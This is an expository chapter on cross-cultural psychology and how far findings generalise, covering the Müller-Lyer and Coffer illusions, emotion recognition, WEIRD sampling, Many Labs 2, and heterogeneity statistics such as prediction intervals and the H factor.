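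Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. The odds of choosing the certain option were about 3.5 times as high when people read about lives saved rather than deaths, compared with about nine times as high in the original 1981 experiment. The effect was still slightly larger than in a replication from before the pandemic, and it was somewhat larger among people who were more worried about the coronavirus.

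The size of the effect also differed between countries, and national wealth didn't reliably explain the differences. The samples were far from representative, since the researchers recruited people through social media, almost three quarters were women, and a fifth came from Finland. The approximately 7,000 participants who said they recognised the problem showed a smaller effect than those who didn't, which gives some support to Gergen's worry about the spread of psychological knowledge.

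Researchers also dispute whether people who change their answer are being inconsistent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when the problem said "exactly 200", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found that it survived this change in larger samples. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but a researcher who compares countries still has to check that each translation is equally ambiguous.

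### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Researchers debate whether culture affects even basic perception, using the Müller-Lyer illusion as a test case. The illusion consists of two equal lines with short fins at both ends. The fins spread outwards on one line and fold back like arrowheads on the other. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to people who have just measured both.

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 samples from around the world on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line change how long it looks. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while San foragers in the Kalahari and mine workers in South Africa seemed barely to see it. Segall's team suggested that people learn the illusion by growing up among carpentered corners. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded fins resemble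 the near corner of a building. People may see a line as longer when they take it to be farther away. In 2010, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made this their leading example of how misleading WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples can be.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly doesn't create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Part of their evidence comes from animals. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food and then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure. The fish preferred the line with the spreading fins, although they had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, where they could never have seen an outside corner. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchins and lizards also respond to the illusion. Pet dogs in Britain didn't, although they lived among the same corners as their owners.

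Another experiment tested nine children in northern India who were born blind from cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and the children saw the figure two days later, shortly after the bandage came off. All nine judged the line with the spreading fins to be longer. If each child had guessed once, the chance of all nine choosing that line would have been 1 in 512.

Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude and the children might have seen more earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that nine out of nine is enough to show that the illusion can occur without normal visual experience. They add that people who have been blind from birth feel the illusion when they trace it in raised lines, including some who can't tell light from dark. In one comparison with sighted people, the illusion was almost equally strong in touch and vision.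 One line had to be 30 per cent longer to seem equal by touch and 28 per cent longer by sight.

Carpentry may not even make the relevant visual patterns more common. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in photographs of natural scenes. In these images, a central line with spreading fins tended to come from a longer object than the same line with folded fins. The bias also appeared in scenes with buildings, but it was no stronger there.

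The original cross-cultural data also have problems. Segall's team often worked through interpreters and couldn't be sure what participants had understood. They also excluded people whose answers looked confused, including anyone who chose the line favoured by the illusion every time. In some samples this removed more than half the participants. With everyone included, the Zulu sample's results are close to the Western ones, although most Zulu houses in the study were round. The Bété of the Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses but showed one of the weakest illusions. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had reported a stronger illusion among two forest peoples in southern India than among the English.

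These findings strongly suggest that people don't need carpentered surroundings to see the illusion, but the data are too poor to show whether its strength varies from place to place. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, the illusion may well be a functional universal, but nobody has shown that it is an accessibility universal.

### Circles and rectangles among the Himba

Newer experiments suggest that surroundings affect some kinds of perception. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared people in the United States and Britain with people in a Namibian town and in rural villages. They report profound differences and reject Amir and Firestone's view that cultural experience has a limited role.

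The most striking result concerns the Coffer illusion, a pattern that looks like rows of sunken ceiling panels but also contains circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first. In traditional Himba villages, 96 per cent saw only circles or saw circles first. blue News (2025) gives a finer breakdown:

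| What participants saw | United States and Britain | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | Under 2% |
| Only circles | 0% | 48% |

About half of the villagers therefore saw both shapes, so they could see the rectangles. Both shapes are in the picture, so neither answer is a mistake. The groups differ in which shape they notice first, which is a separate question from whether two equal lines look unequal.

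The project also included illusions in which people do make mistakes. According to *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (Rogers, 2025), it covered six illusions in all. On four of them, the villagers' answers differed overwhelmingly from those of the Americans and Britons, and the townspeople's answers fell in between. In one figure, shading makes parallel lines appear to slant, but most villagers saw them as parallel.

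An illusion found in other species can still vary in strength among people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger when smaller circles surround it, and guppies behave as if they see this too. De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues found the illusion in the same direction among Himba and English participants, but it was weaker among the Himba, who therefore judged the sizes more accurately. Replacing the surrounding circles with diamonds weakened the illusion by the same amount in both groups.

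It is unclear which part of Himba life matters. Round huts are one possibility, but villagers may also have had less schooling and less practice with printed pictures and screens. The intermediate results from the town fit all of these explanations. Researchers could distinguish between some of them by comparing children who go to school with children from the same village who don't.

### Facial expressions of emotion

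The Himba also took part in research on a disputed question, whether people everywhere recognise the same emotions in a face. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who worked with the Fore of Papua New Guinea in the late 1960s. They chose people who had seen no films and had little contact with outsiders. Each participant heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and picked the matching face from two or three photographs. Most chose the expected face for happiness, sadness, anger and disgust, but they couldn't reliably tell fear from surprise.

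Lisa Feldman Barrett, Maria Gendron and colleagues think this method gives participants too much help. The story supplies the emotion, and with only three faces to choose from, people can succeed by elimination. Someone who hears a sad story and sees one smile and two frowns can rule out the smile just by telling pleasant from unpleasant.

In an experiment published in 2014, Gendron, Barrett and colleagues asked Himba and American participants to sort 36 photographs of six facial expressions into piles by feeling, without giving them stories or answers to choose from. The Americans' piles matched the six categories more closely, especially when they heard a list of emotion words first. The Himba put many of the smiling faces together but often mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They also tended to describe faces by what the person was doing, such as laughing or looking, rather than by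 a feeling.

Sorting is harder than matching, and people can sort the same faces in many sensible ways, so the Himba may have seen distinctions they didn't use. This can't explain other results. In 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to pick the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Westerners usually call afraid, as the one making a threat.

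People might make the same faces everywhere and interpret them differently, so studying how people recognise expressions answers only part of the question. In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues concluded that adults in the cities studied scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. That is more often than chance, but people also scowl when they concentrate or hear a bad joke, so a scowl is a poor guide to whether someone is angry.

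Ekman usually explained such variation by "display rules", which teach people in a culture when to hide or exaggerate an expression. The idea is reasonable, but researchers can use it to explain away any missing expression unless they state the rule first. Friesen tried to test it by filming Japanese and American students as they watched unpleasant films. The two groups made similar faces when alone, but the Japanese students smiled more when an experimenter was present. This fits a display rule, although people may also smile in company to communicate with the other person rather than to hide a feeling.

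Evidence from people who have never seen a face is harder for Barrett's side to explain. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham photographed judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Those who had been blind from birth made much the same faces on winning or losing as sighted competitors. They can't have copied these expressions by sight, although other people may have commented on or encouraged them.

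A much larger study, published by Alan Cowen and colleagues in 2021, points the same way. They used a computer program to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or firework displays, across the world, and that about 70 per cent of the pattern was common to 12 world regions. But the program had learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, and people who upload videos share a good deal of culture.

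Some links between situations and facial movements seem to be widespread and don't depend on people copying faces they have seen. But evidence from the Himba, the Trobriand Islanders and city-dwellers who were angry doesn't fit the stronger claim that each basic emotion has one expression that everyone makes and recognises.

### Separating shared biology from shared culture

As with social norms, finding a trait everywhere doesn't show that it is innate. Norenzayan and colleagues point out that societies borrowed calendars and counting systems or invented them independently. Amir and Firestone note that tooth decay occurs in all known societies because everybody eats. Researchers therefore look for people or animals that lack one of the possible influences on the trait.

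Babies have had less time to learn than adults, but they hear voices in the womb and learn quickly after birth. Researchers must also infer what a baby thinks from where it looks, so the evidence on snakes could reflect interest rather than fear. A trait that is absent at birth isn't necessarily learned, since beards and adult teeth also develop later. The Indian children with cataracts avoided some of these problems because they were old enough to answer questions but had almost no visual experience, though they had spent at least eight years handling objects.

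Other species have no human culture, so a trait we share with them probably doesn't depend on it. But the resemblance may be superficial. Guppies and humans could be susceptible to the same illusion because of different brain processes, or because they independently evolved the same solution to a problem. Captive animals also learn from their keepers. A negative result in a single species, such as dogs, is weak evidence about humans.

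Isolated societies are the best test of whether a shared trait was borrowed, because outside ideas are less likely to have reached them. But few are completely isolated, and even the Fore had met some outsiders. Isolation brings other difficulties. A small group can lose a practice, as the Northern Aché lost lullabies, and customs can suppress a tendency, as sharing may do among the Hadza. People who have never taken a psychological test may also misunderstand it and so appear different when they aren't.

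Studies of migrants can help test whether a difference between populations is genetic. A genetic difference should persist when families move. Norenzayan and colleagues report that Asian Americans usually fall between people in Asia and Americans of European descent on psychological measures. By the third generation, Asian Canadians are indistinguishable from other Canadians on the measures studied. This is good evidence that the differences are largely cultural. Comparing migrants with relatives who stayed behind would strengthen this evidence, since people who emigrate may have been unusual to begin with. Even a difference that lasted wouldn't prove a genetic cause, because parents pass on customs as well as genes.

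Each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way, so a conclusion is safest when several kinds support it. The Müller-Lyer illusion affects fish, newly sighted children, and blind adults who feel the figure with their fingertips, and it is hard to think of one error that could explain all three results. No comparable range of evidence supports loss aversion.

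## How far a finding can be generalised

Psychologists test a tendency in a few populations and usually want to know whether it holds in others. How far they can generalise the result depends on the tendency's average strength, how much it varies between populations, and how the researchers chose the populations and tasks.

### The average and the next population

Suppose researchers in many countries test whether a monthly text message makes people save more money. They measure the effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.30 means that the message raises average savings by three-tenths of a standard deviation. A *random-effects model* allows the message to work better in some countries than in others:

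true effect in a country = μ + u

observed effect in that country = μ + u + e

Here μ is the mean of the true effects, and u is the difference between one country's true effect and that mean. The standard deviation of u is the heterogeneity, τ. The sampling error, e, arises because researchers test only some of the people in each country.

Researchers estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, from how much more the results vary than they would from sampling error alone. If the results have a variance of 0.05 and sampling error accounts for 0.01 of it, the true effects have a variance of about 0.04, so τ is about 0.20.

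Suppose that μ is 0.30, τ is 0.20, the researchers know both values exactly, and the true effects follow a bell curve. Then 95 per cent of countries have a true effect in this range:

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.20 = −0.09 to 0.69

This is the 95 per cent prediction interval. Even the direction of the effect varies between countries. The mean effect is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the message increases saving in about 93 per cent of countries and reduces it in the other 7 per cent.

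Many papers report only a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers have estimated the mean. The table gives both intervals for different numbers of countries, assuming that τ is known and each country's result has a standard error of 0.10.

| Countries studied | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 to 0.44 | −0.12 to 0.72 |
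| 40 | 0.23 to 0.37 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 160 | 0.27 to 0.33 | −0.09 to 0.69 |

Studying more countries narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval hardly changes because the message's effect really differs between countries. Someone who saw only the confidence interval for 160 countries might think the message worked about equally well everywhere, although it backfires in about one country in 15.

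Researchers have to estimate τ too, and with only a few countries the estimate can be badly wrong. The bell curve may also be a poor description of how populations vary. Hadza near Mangola showed a strong endowment effect, while Hadza in isolated camps showed none. If populations fall into two groups like this, few may be near the mean.

### Counting countries

Some studies report only whether each country showed a pattern. In the prospect theory replication, for example, changing a reference point shifted people's choices in all 19 countries. There could still be more exceptions among other countries than this result suggests.

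Suppose researchers draw 19 populations at random and independently, and all 19 have a trait. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, up to about 15 per cent of the world's populations could still lack it. If p is the share of populations that have the trait, the chance that all 19 have it is p¹⁹, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.854.

| Populations tested, all with the trait | Share that could still lack it (95% bound) |
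|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Real samples are worse than this because researchers don't choose countries at random. They tend to work where they have colleagues, funding and a university, and the places they leave out may be the ones most likely to differ.

Countries aren't independent either, since neighbours share languages, religions, schools and ancestors. Fourteen of the 19 countries in the replication were in Europe, so researchers would learn less from adding a fifteenth European country than from adding a first one from Central Africa. Treating the 14 as a single case would be too extreme, but it would leave only six independent cases, and up to 39 per cent of populations could then lack the trait.

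The calculation also leaves out everything else researchers know about a trait. They can reasonably expect thirst in nearly every population because lacking it is so dangerous, but they have no such reason to expect a particular answer to a question about a gamble.

### WEIRD samples and their critics

*The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009; journal version 2010) makes the best-known case against generalising from psychology's usual participants. It cites Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading journals in six areas of psychology between 2003 and 2007. In those journals, 68 per cent of participants came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. A randomly chosen American was 300 times more likely to take part in one of these studies than a randomly chosen person from outside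 the West. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

Henrich and colleagues think it is reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people everywhere are similar in the relevant respect. Generalising may also be acceptable if the sample is near the middle of the human range, because the result will then be roughly typical. They argue that WEIRD people often fail this second condition, because they are at or near the extreme on measures of fairness, reasoning, self-image and vision.

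In "The Weirdest People in the World?", Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan write that they have "little doubt" that a full accounting would find many similarities between peoples. But they argue that psychologists can't yet tell which traits are universal, because nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of society.

"The Weirdest People in the World?" argues that psychology relies on narrow samples, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that people in these societies are often at the extremes of human variation. The second claim is harder to assess. The paper reviews existing comparisons between populations, and researchers are probably more likely to make such comparisons where they expect a difference. The review therefore shows that WEIRD people can be unusual, but not how often a typical psychological finding fails elsewhere. One of its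 leading examples, the Müller-Lyer illusion, has also become much less convincing.

Other critics accept the argument but dislike the label "WEIRD". Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* suggests that "educated", "rich" and "democratic" are rather flattering traits that Westerners would pick to describe themselves. A Brazilian visitor to an American university noticed other traits in the students, including their size, clumsiness and conformity to one another. The causes of psychological differences may also be missing from the list. For example, ways of raising small children can vary between equally rich societies.

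Comparing Western with "small-scale" societies also leaves out city-dwellers in Asia, Africa and Latin America, who make up a large share of humanity. Neuroanthropology recommends choosing a comparison group for a difference that might cause the trait, rather than because it is conveniently non-Western.

Recent surveys of journals suggest that the samples have changed little. Petrutiu (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples from 661 articles published in five British journals between 2021 and 2023. Only 8.7 per cent of the samples came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* reports that 9 per cent of the samples in *Psychological Science* in early 2023 were non-Western, compared with 10 per cent in both 2014 and 2017.

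These percentages depend on who counts as Western. Mostafa Salari Rad and colleagues also surveyed *Psychological Science*. Singal (2018), in *Psychology research is still fixated on a tiny fraction of humans*, reports that they found nearly 95 per cent of samples were Western. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* reports that over 70 per cent of the samples in 2017 were WEIRD. The two accounts may use different definitions or years, but both figures are far above the West's share of the world's population.

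Combining studies doesn't show that a finding generalises if they all recruit similar people. Górski (2026), in *The Weird Essence*, looked at 322 meta-analyses that *Psychological Bulletin* published between 1988 and 2023 and found that 92 per cent of their samples came from WEIRD countries. Recruiting more people from the same countries doesn't solve this. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* covers 728 articles with over 200 million participants in total, but in a random-effects model of countries, even a million people from one country only help researchers estimate the effect of that country.

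### Many Labs 2

When a finding fails to replicate, its defenders often suggest that the new participants differed from the original ones. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested how much samples and settings matter by repeating 28 published experiments. It recruited 125 samples, totalling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and ran each experiment with about half of the samples. Fifteen of the effects replicated by the usual statistical standard. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

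An effect that failed because it exists only in certain populations should have been strong in some samples and absent or reversed in others. This rarely happened in *Many Labs 2*. Eleven of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples, but only one of those had an average near zero. Only one effect had a τ above 0.20, and eight more had a τ of about 0.10. The results depended much more on the effect being studied than on where it was studied.

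Even with a τ of 0.10, an effect can reverse in some populations if its mean is small. If the mean were 0.15, the effect would be negative in about 7 per cent of populations, the same as for the savings message, because the mean is again 1.5 times τ. Most of the effects that varied in *Many Labs 2* were larger than average, though, so they would reverse less often.

*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) criticises the project's exploratory test of whether culture affects the results, which about 50 later articles have cited. Three of the critics, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, have an earlier argument to defend, but the criticisms are specific. The United States supplied 39 per cent of the participants, and every sample came from a university or an online marketplace for paid tasks.

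To measure how varied the countries were, the critics used an index of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On average, participants were in a country 0.062 away from the United States, closer than Germany is (0.069). Worldwide, the distances reach about 0.3.

For the exploratory test, Klein and colleagues sorted the countries into two groups, WEIRD and less WEIRD. They put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other. They classified participants by the country where they took part, although 61 per cent of those in the United Arab Emirates and 45 per cent of those in Canada were migrants.

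Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated similar projects to find out whether this comparison could have detected a cultural difference. They gave Americans an effect of 0.35 and made the effect shrink steadily with cultural distance:

| Effect in the most distant country | Simulated projects that detected the difference between the two groups |
|---|---|
| 0.175 (half as large) | 4% |
| 0 (no effect) | 28% |

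The comparison would usually have missed a difference even if an effect had vanished completely in the most distant country. Finding little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD countries is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The critics' work does not show that culture has a large effect. When they reanalysed the real data with their continuous measure of cultural distance, the conclusions hardly changed. They point out that several general measures of variation between samples were higher in the real project than in most of their simulations, which might mean that culture has a strong influence. But they simulated only cultural variation, and real samples also differ in translation quality and in how carefully people answer.

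Some of the experiments shouldn't give the same result everywhere, even if the theory behind them is correct. One concerned what people associate with living in the north or the south of a city. If the associations depend on where the rich live, cities where the rich live in different areas should produce different results, and finding the same result in all of them would count against the theory. The rule connecting where the rich live to what people associate with each area might still be universal, as with jealousy and fathers' investment.

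*Many Labs 2* is good evidence against the excuse that a failed replication would have succeeded with slightly different students. It can't show how similar those students are to the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school.

### Populations, designs and analyses

A second study can differ from the first in its participants, its task or how the researchers analyse the data. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) compared these sources of variation in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* by collecting 86 meta-analyses in which researchers had varied only one of them.

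To see how much a finding varies between populations, researchers have used projects such as *Many Labs 2*, in which every laboratory runs the same experiment. To isolate the effect of design, they randomly assign people from one population to different experiments that test the same hypothesis. *Competition and moral behavior*, for instance, used 45 experimental designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour, and the results differed far more than chance would explain. To see the effect of analysis, several teams test one hypothesis on the same data.

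Holzmeister and colleagues summarised the variation with a factor called H:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of a typical study, the part of its uncertainty that comes from sampling people. If H is 1, the true effects don't vary. If H is 2, a researcher making a general claim should double the standard error.

| What varied | Meta-analyses | Median H | Median τ, in standard deviations |
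|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | No common scale |

The choice of task and analysis seems to matter much more than the choice of population. H exaggerates some contrasts because it depends on study size as well as τ. With a τ of 0.20, H is 1.4 if the standard error is 0.20 but 4.1 if it is 0.05. However, the median τ is also nearly four times as large for designs as for populations, so study size can't explain the whole difference.

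The consequences are easiest to see with a prediction interval. Take an effect with a mean of 0.30 and the median values of τ from the table. If another team repeats the same experiment in a new population, the true effect should be between 0.18 and 0.42. If they also design their own experiment, the two variances add up:

τ = √(0.06² + 0.23²) = 0.24

The interval then runs from about −0.17 to 0.77. This is only an illustration, since the two medians come from different sets of studies and Holzmeister and colleagues are reluctant to add them together. But it shows how a finding can replicate reliably across laboratories and still fail when someone tests the same idea in another way.

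They also calculate how often a single significant result is correct. If 30 per cent of tested hypotheses are true and each study has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, a significant result is correct 88.5 per cent of the time when H is 1. When H is 2, it is correct about the general claim 49.2 per cent of the time. The main reason is that a hypothesis that is false on average becomes more likely to look true in one particular design, with the chance rising from 5 per cent to about 33 per cent.

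All these estimates are uncertain. Those for design come from only two papers and those for analysis from three. Removing two outlying analyses from one project reduced its H from 12.69 to 2.72. The estimate for populations may be too low, because most of the samples were university students in Western countries and many of the effects were close to zero everywhere. The estimates do not show that culture matters less than method in general, because researchers have varied their methods widely but their populations only a little.

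Meta-analyses disagree about the average size of loss aversion largely because they include different tasks. But the gap in loss aversion between students and the American public shows that the population can also matter a great deal, even within one country.

### Sampling stimuli and tasks

Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2022) that psychologists' statistics rarely match their conclusions. Psychologists treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, which allows them to generalise to other people. But they seldom do the same for the words, pictures, tasks or laboratories they use, although they want to generalise beyond those too.

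The savings messages show why this matters. Suppose researchers want to know whether messages about losses work better than messages about gains. They write four of each kind and randomly send one message to each of 10,000 people. In truth the two kinds are equally effective on average, but individual messages differ because some are clearer or friendlier than others. If the effects of single messages have a standard deviation of 0.10, the luck of which ones the researchers wrote adds this much error to the comparison:

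√(0.10²/4 + 0.10²/4) = 0.07

The error from sampling people is about 0.02. If the researchers count only this smaller error, they will report a significant difference about 59 per cent of the time, although no real difference exists. Recruiting a million people would make the problem worse, because the researchers would become more certain about the same eight messages. Writing 50 messages of each kind would reduce the error from the messages to 0.02.

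Analysing the messages as a random sample would make the false alarms much rarer and show the researchers how little they can learn from eight messages. With only one message of each kind, no statistical method could separate the difference between losses and gains from the other differences between the two messages.

The concern is older than Yarkoni's paper. According to *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, Epstein warned during social psychology's earlier crisis that even a replicable result was unlikely to hold if the stimuli changed slightly. Holzmeister and colleagues found large differences between designs, which suggests that he had a point.

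Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç replied to Yarkoni in 2022 that nobody can define the complete set of possible tests of a psychological idea, so researchers can't sample from it. This is a real difficulty, because researchers can list the world's countries but not every task that might measure loss aversion. They can still vary the features that should matter according to competing theories, such as the range of the bets, and check whether the result holds.

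Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips made a different objection, that much of the variation between stimuli is systematic rather than random. If loss messages work better for people in debt and worse for everyone else, a researcher learns more by testing that rule than by estimating τ. The two approaches are compatible, because a large τ is often the first sign that such a rule exists.

### Stating the limits of a finding

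In 2017 Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper should include a statement of *constraints on generality*. The researchers would say which people, materials and settings they expect their result to hold for, and why. For the savings message, they might write:

- We expect the message to increase saving among adults who have a bank account and a regular wage.
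- We expect no effect among people who have nothing left to save at the end of the month.
- We have no evidence about messages that arrive less than once a month, or about countries where few people have bank accounts.

A finding published with a statement of whom it should apply to works much like a hedged law with its scope and known exceptions written out. If researchers say a message should work for people with bank accounts and wages, and it then fails among such people, they can't blame the new sample.

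A vague statement of a finding's limits achieves very little. Replication Index complains that papers now end by admitting that the sample was WEIRD and calling for research on other populations "by someone else", without changing their theory or conclusions. Martingano (2026) found a similar gap between words and practice in a survey of journals. Nearly all had adopted some practices, such as justifying the sample, but analyses of diversity were much less common.

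Testing how far a finding generalises requires other populations, and the best choice depends on the question. A researcher who suspects that a trait is universal should look for populations that differ in as many ways as possible, because a result that holds in all of them probably doesn't depend on any of those differences. To find out why two populations differ, she needs populations that are alike in most respects but differ in the suspected cause, like the two groups of Hadza camps.

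*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* recommends large collaborations such as the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that tests whether effects hold across cultures, including outside rich countries. Large studies can still lack variety. For example, a fifth of the participants in the 47-country test of the disease problem were in Finland. Holzmeister and colleagues go further and propose that researchers plan fewer, much larger projects that deliberately vary the population, the design and the analysis together. Such projects would be expensive, but they could estimate all three kinds of variation for the same effect, which existing research can't do.

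### Using an average in policy

Governments have used psychological research to design pension schemes, health warnings and tax letters. Małecka (2021), in *Knowledge, behaviour, and policy*, argues that supporters of these policies oversimplify the research, describing loss aversion and similar tendencies as robust facts about how people decide and paying too little attention to disagreements among researchers.

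A policy can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. When employers enrol workers in a pension scheme automatically, many more stay in it than would have signed up. They might stay because leaving feels like a loss or because they never get round to leaving, and the employer may not need to know which. The explanation matters when someone wants to apply the policy to a new problem, because loss aversion and inertia predict different results there.

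An average effect is most useful to an organisation that will act in many places. A charity that sends the savings message in 100 countries similar to those in the research can expect an average effect of about 0.30, with the message backfiring in about seven of them. A government acting in one country has to consider the whole prediction interval. If the message is worth its cost only when the effect is above 0.20, there is a 31 per cent chance that sending it will waste money.

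A local trial can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose a small trial in the new country finds no effect, with a standard error of 0.20. That is the same as τ, so the trial and the international average deserve equal weight:

best estimate = (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15

The government should consider both its own trial and the effect found in 40 other countries. The local trial should count for more if its country is very unlike those in the research.

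Courts have an even harder problem, because they must reach a conclusion about one person. Brewin (2022) warns that overgeneralisations such as "memory decays with time" are beginning to appear in legal judgements and guidance. Even if memories fade on average, some last for decades, and a judge has to decide whether this witness remembers this event correctly.
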